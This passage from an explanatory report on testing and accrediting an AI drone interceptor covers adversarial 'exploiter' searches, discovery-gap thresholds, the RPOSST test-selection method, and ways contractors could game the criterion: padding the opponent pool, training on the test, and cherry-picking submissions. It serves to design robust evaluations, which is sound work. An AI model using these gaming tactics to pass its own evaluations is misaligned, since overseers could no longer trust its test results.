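Before accepting the figure of 46, the testers should replay the worst known opponent and the new one with fresh random events. The lowest of 40 measured results is partly due to bad luck. If the interceptor's true success rate were 85% against every opponent, and testers ran 100 engagements against each, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 77%. The same error affects an exploiter chosen as the best of 20. Here the gap is too large for chance to explain, but a gap of 12 points might disappear on replay.

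The failure means that the test population is inadequate, but that alone does not settle whether the interceptor is good enough to buy. The results below, also invented, show why an official needs to judge both.

| Worst result in the population | Worst result found by search | Gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 35% | 46 points | The test missed a serious weakness |
| 37% | 35% | 2 points | The test is adequate, and it shows a weak system |
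| 81% | 78% | 3 points | The test is adequate for this search, and the system did well |

A programme that reports only the gap could therefore get a terrible interceptor accredited. It could even engineer a small gap by adding an opponent with 500 drones to the population, because that opponent would reduce the interceptor's score to zero and no search limited to 12 drones could find a lower one. The criterion has to require that every opponent counted towards the gap is admissible, and the buyer has to set a separate minimum for the system's worst result.

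After the failure, the testers add the battery-draining attack to the population. The old search now gives a gap of zero, so they must order a new search. Meanwhile, the developers retrain the interceptor, which then succeeds in 88% of engagements against that attack and in at least 80% against everything else in the population. If the new search finds a variation that holds the interceptor to 52%, the gap is 28 points and the test fails again. Much the same happened with the Go program that trained through nine rounds of attack.

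### Choosing a small test from a large pool

Testing against every opponent after every software update may be too expensive. Testers could instead select a few opponents with RPOSST (robust population optimization for a small set of test cases), a method from Morrill and colleagues.

The method starts from a table of how some existing systems, called tuning policies, perform against the whole pool of opponents. The invented table below gives success rates for three interceptors.

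| | Rush from north | Rush from south | Decoy | Jamming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | 90% | 88% | 60% | 62% | 75% |
| Interceptor B | 70% | 72% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Interceptor C | 50% | 52% | 40% | 38% | 45% |

Suppose testers have the resources for only two opponents. The two rushes give Interceptor A an average of 89%, which is 14 points too high. A northern rush and a decoy give all three interceptors exactly the right average, so the method would rank that pair higher.

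When the pool is large, the method finds the best choice by treating the problem as a game between two players. The first chooses the opponents for the small test and their weights. The second looks for cases in which that test gives the wrong score. Each case pairs a system to be tested with a set of weights for the full pool, because testers may later change their minds about which opponents matter most. In each round, the software draws N cases and the second player keeps the k on which the small test is most wrong. With k = 1 and N = 100, the first player is designing the test for roughly the worst 1% of cases. The first player adjusts the weights after each round, and the errors approach the lowest that any test of that size can guarantee.

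Morrill and colleagues tried the method on 46 drivers in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, of which 43 were trained and three were built into the game. It cut the pool of opponents to two, and chose the same two in 90 of 100 runs. One was an even match for many of the drivers, so races against it were informative. The other was weaker in many ways and the best drivers almost always beat it, but races against it separated the worst drivers from the rest. Races against these two opponents identified the same three leading drivers as races against all 46.

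The researchers also hid some policies from the method to see how accurately its tests would score them. On data from the 15 programs in the 2017 no-limit poker competition, it made substantially smaller errors than the alternatives on the hardest cases. In a simple overtaking game, it was almost always among the best methods, even though it learned from only 20 policies and had to predict scores for 480 hidden ones. It had no clear advantage in a version of the racing test that penalised collisions, where every method made larger errors.

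The mathematical guarantee extends to a future system only if that system behaves like some mixture of the tuning policies. A new interceptor with a new flaw may not behave like any such mixture, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

The larger limitation for accreditation is that the method is designed to reproduce an average. Suppose an interceptor beats 45 opponents 90% of the time and always loses to the forty-sixth. That opponent lowers the interceptor's average by only about two points, so a small test can leave it out and still predict the average well. Morrill and colleagues tested weightings that favoured difficult opponents, but they measured difficulty across all the tuning policies, so an exploiter that decisively beats one system and loses to the others would not count as difficult.

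RPOSST is therefore better suited to routine retesting than to the search requirement. Testers could use it to pick four of the 40 opponents for a quick check of each update. They should also include the known opponents against which that system performs worst, even if RPOSST does not select them.

### The case against a numerical criterion

*Goodhart's Law*, a 2022 report by Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues from the defence research centre CNA, gives the standard warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Rewarding people for doing well on a measure gives them a reason to manipulate it, and the system can get worse while the measure improves.

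This could happen to the draft criterion in several ways. A contractor that needs a higher diversity score can add opponents that lose in unusual ways. One that needs a smaller gap can argue for a tighter admissible set, a shorter search or a less capable search team. None of these changes makes the interceptor safer, but a contractor could offer a respectable reason for each.

Developers can also train on the test. Suppose they obtain all 40 opponents and train the interceptor until it beats each of them at least 95% of the time. The worst result in the population improves by 14 points. If the interceptor still wins only 35% of the time against the battery-draining attack, the discovery gap grows from 46 points to 60. An official who sees only the population scores would think the system had become much safer.

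The Department of Defense's AI guidebook similarly cautions that the wrong metric can do more harm than having none. It gives the example of an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. It also warns that improving a learned system's average or peak performance can make its rare failures worse. A developer under pressure to raise the 92% might therefore lower the 35%.

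Even a score that nobody has manipulated may measure the wrong thing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. An interceptor could do well in every simulated engagement and still fail in use because its operators switched it off after a week of false alarms.

Sceptics who accept all this would rather rely on judgement supported by a wide range of evidence. They can organise that evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes the usual form. Testers state a main claim, break it into narrower claims until they can support each with evidence, and explain how the evidence supports the claim. They also record "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to answer them.

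For the interceptor, the main claim might be that it protects the depot against raids of up to 12 drones. The narrower claims would concern the realism of the simulator, the choice of opponents, the results of the search and the operators' ability to take over. A defeater might be that all 20 searches started from random play, so they could all have missed the same attack. An assurance case requires the testers to record this objection, which they could not express in a threshold.

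The sceptics would also put more effort into red teams after the system enters service. The Department of Defense argues that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continued monitoring and red-teaming in the field. Field red teams work with the real system and its real operators, and nobody can pass their test by learning a fixed list of opponents.

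This is a strong case against relying on a number alone, but the guidebooks don't go as far as the sceptics. The Department of Defense recommends quantitative metrics, assurance cases and red teams together, without ranking them. It also lists the drawbacks of assurance cases, which take a lot of time, become intricate for complex systems and give testers no easy way to calculate how confident to be.

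An assurance case with no threshold also lets a team that wants its interceptor approved dismiss the battery-draining attack as unlikely. That is harder if the team agreed beforehand that a gap above 10 points means failure. The draft criterion would work best inside an assurance case, where the gap is one piece of evidence and the defeaters list what the search could have missed.

Red teams in the field can't replace a computer search for weaknesses before purchase. If 12 days of computing can reveal that an interceptor stops only 35% of one kind of raid, it would be reckless for the army to buy 500 of them and leave a red team or the enemy to find this out later.

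### Secrecy, renewal and expiry

Testers can guard against training on the test by keeping some opponents secret. They can publish the nine named tactics, since developers need to know the threat, but withhold the particular opponents that carry them out. An interceptor that has memorised the timing of a known opponent will probably fail to stop a decoy raid it hasn't seen, while one that has learned to stop decoy raids in general should succeed.

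Secrecy lasts longer if developers can't submit versions as often as they like. Suppose they submit 20 versions, all with a true success rate of 80%, and testers run 100 engagements with each. The best result will typically be about 87%. The developers could choose that version in good faith, even though it is no better than the others. Testers can limit the number of submissions and measure the chosen version again with new engagements.

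Testers also need a way to tell developers what went wrong. When a held-out opponent exposes a flaw, the testers could release that opponent to the developers, move it to the known part of the population and train a replacement, which would keep renewing the hidden set. The Department of Defense already expects independent test data to grow and wants programmes to plan for that growth in their requirements and test documents.

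An independent search is harder to game than any stored set of opponents, because the exploiter doesn't exist until the developers have frozen their system. The developers can legitimately run similar searches themselves and fix what they find. But they may fix only the weaknesses that one algorithm can find, so the independent team should use some methods that the developers don't know about.

Every search result should expire when the developers retrain the system, because the discovery gap applies to only one frozen policy. The Department of Defense already tells programmes to set criteria that trigger new testing after a system enters service. Any change to the system's policy would be a suitable trigger for at least some new searching.

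The difficulty is that if developers release an update every week and a full search takes 12 days, each result will arrive after the version it describes has been replaced. A workable compromise would be to base the amount of searching on the decision it will inform.

| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| Weekly update in development | A small set chosen by RPOSST, plus the worst known opponents |
| Update to systems already in service | Old exploiters, each retrained briefly against the new version |
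| First fielding or a major retraining | The full independent search |
| New enemy equipment or a much better search algorithm | The full search again, even if the system hasn't changed |

Retraining old exploiters takes less computing than training new ones from scratch. It is likely to catch variations on known attacks but less likely to find an entirely new one. Programmes would therefore have to limit how many small updates they can make between full searches, because together those updates could produce a different system from the one originally tested.

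Expiry is a more basic problem for systems that keep learning in service. The Department of Defense says that test results for such a system are only a snapshot. The system has no frozen policy to search, so the original may have changed by the time an exploiter has trained against a copy. For now, the draft criterion could apply to these systems only if their owners switched off learning between tests.

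### Who would run the search?

The developers have the software, the simulator and the engineers who know where the system is likely to break. They also lose money if the search finds a weakness. They should run their own searches, but an accrediting official shouldn't rely on those searches alone.

The services' operational test agencies are more independent and already accredit simulations for their tests. To run a search, they would need a working copy of the system. The Department of Defense tells test organisations to help write contracts that give them access to developers' models, including the trained parameters. But it acknowledges that in some programmes the government cannot query the learned component separately. The search team would then have to test the system as a whole, seeing only its inputs and outputs. An exploiter can still learn that way, but the contractor must at least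 supply a version that runs fast enough for millions of engagements.

The agencies may also lack the people and the guidance. In 2023 the National Academies concluded that the US Department of the Air Force could not successfully bring AI into its systems unless it significantly improved its ability to test AI. The Department of Defense cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the department had issued no AI-specific guidance for acquiring major systems that contain AI.

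Oversight has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's test-review office, cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cut leaves fewer people to ask whether a search was long enough, or whether an admissible set left out the attack that mattered. It doesn't directly remove anyone who would train exploiters, because DOT&E doesn't normally run tests itself.

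A small central team could serve several programmes. It would keep the held-out opponents, maintain the search software and gain experience from each system it attacked. Intelligence analysts would set the limits on the enemy's equipment before each search, and the test agency would decide whether the result met the threshold. One team would be cheaper than a separate team for each programme, but any weakness it habitually overlooked would be missed in all of them.

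Outside contractors could supply some variety in opponents. A programme might pay each contractor a fixed fee, plus a bonus for any admissible opponent that does more damage than the most damaging one already known. The bonus should depend on the additional damage, since paying for each exploit would encourage contractors to submit many versions of the same attack. The test agency would replay every submission on its own computers before paying.
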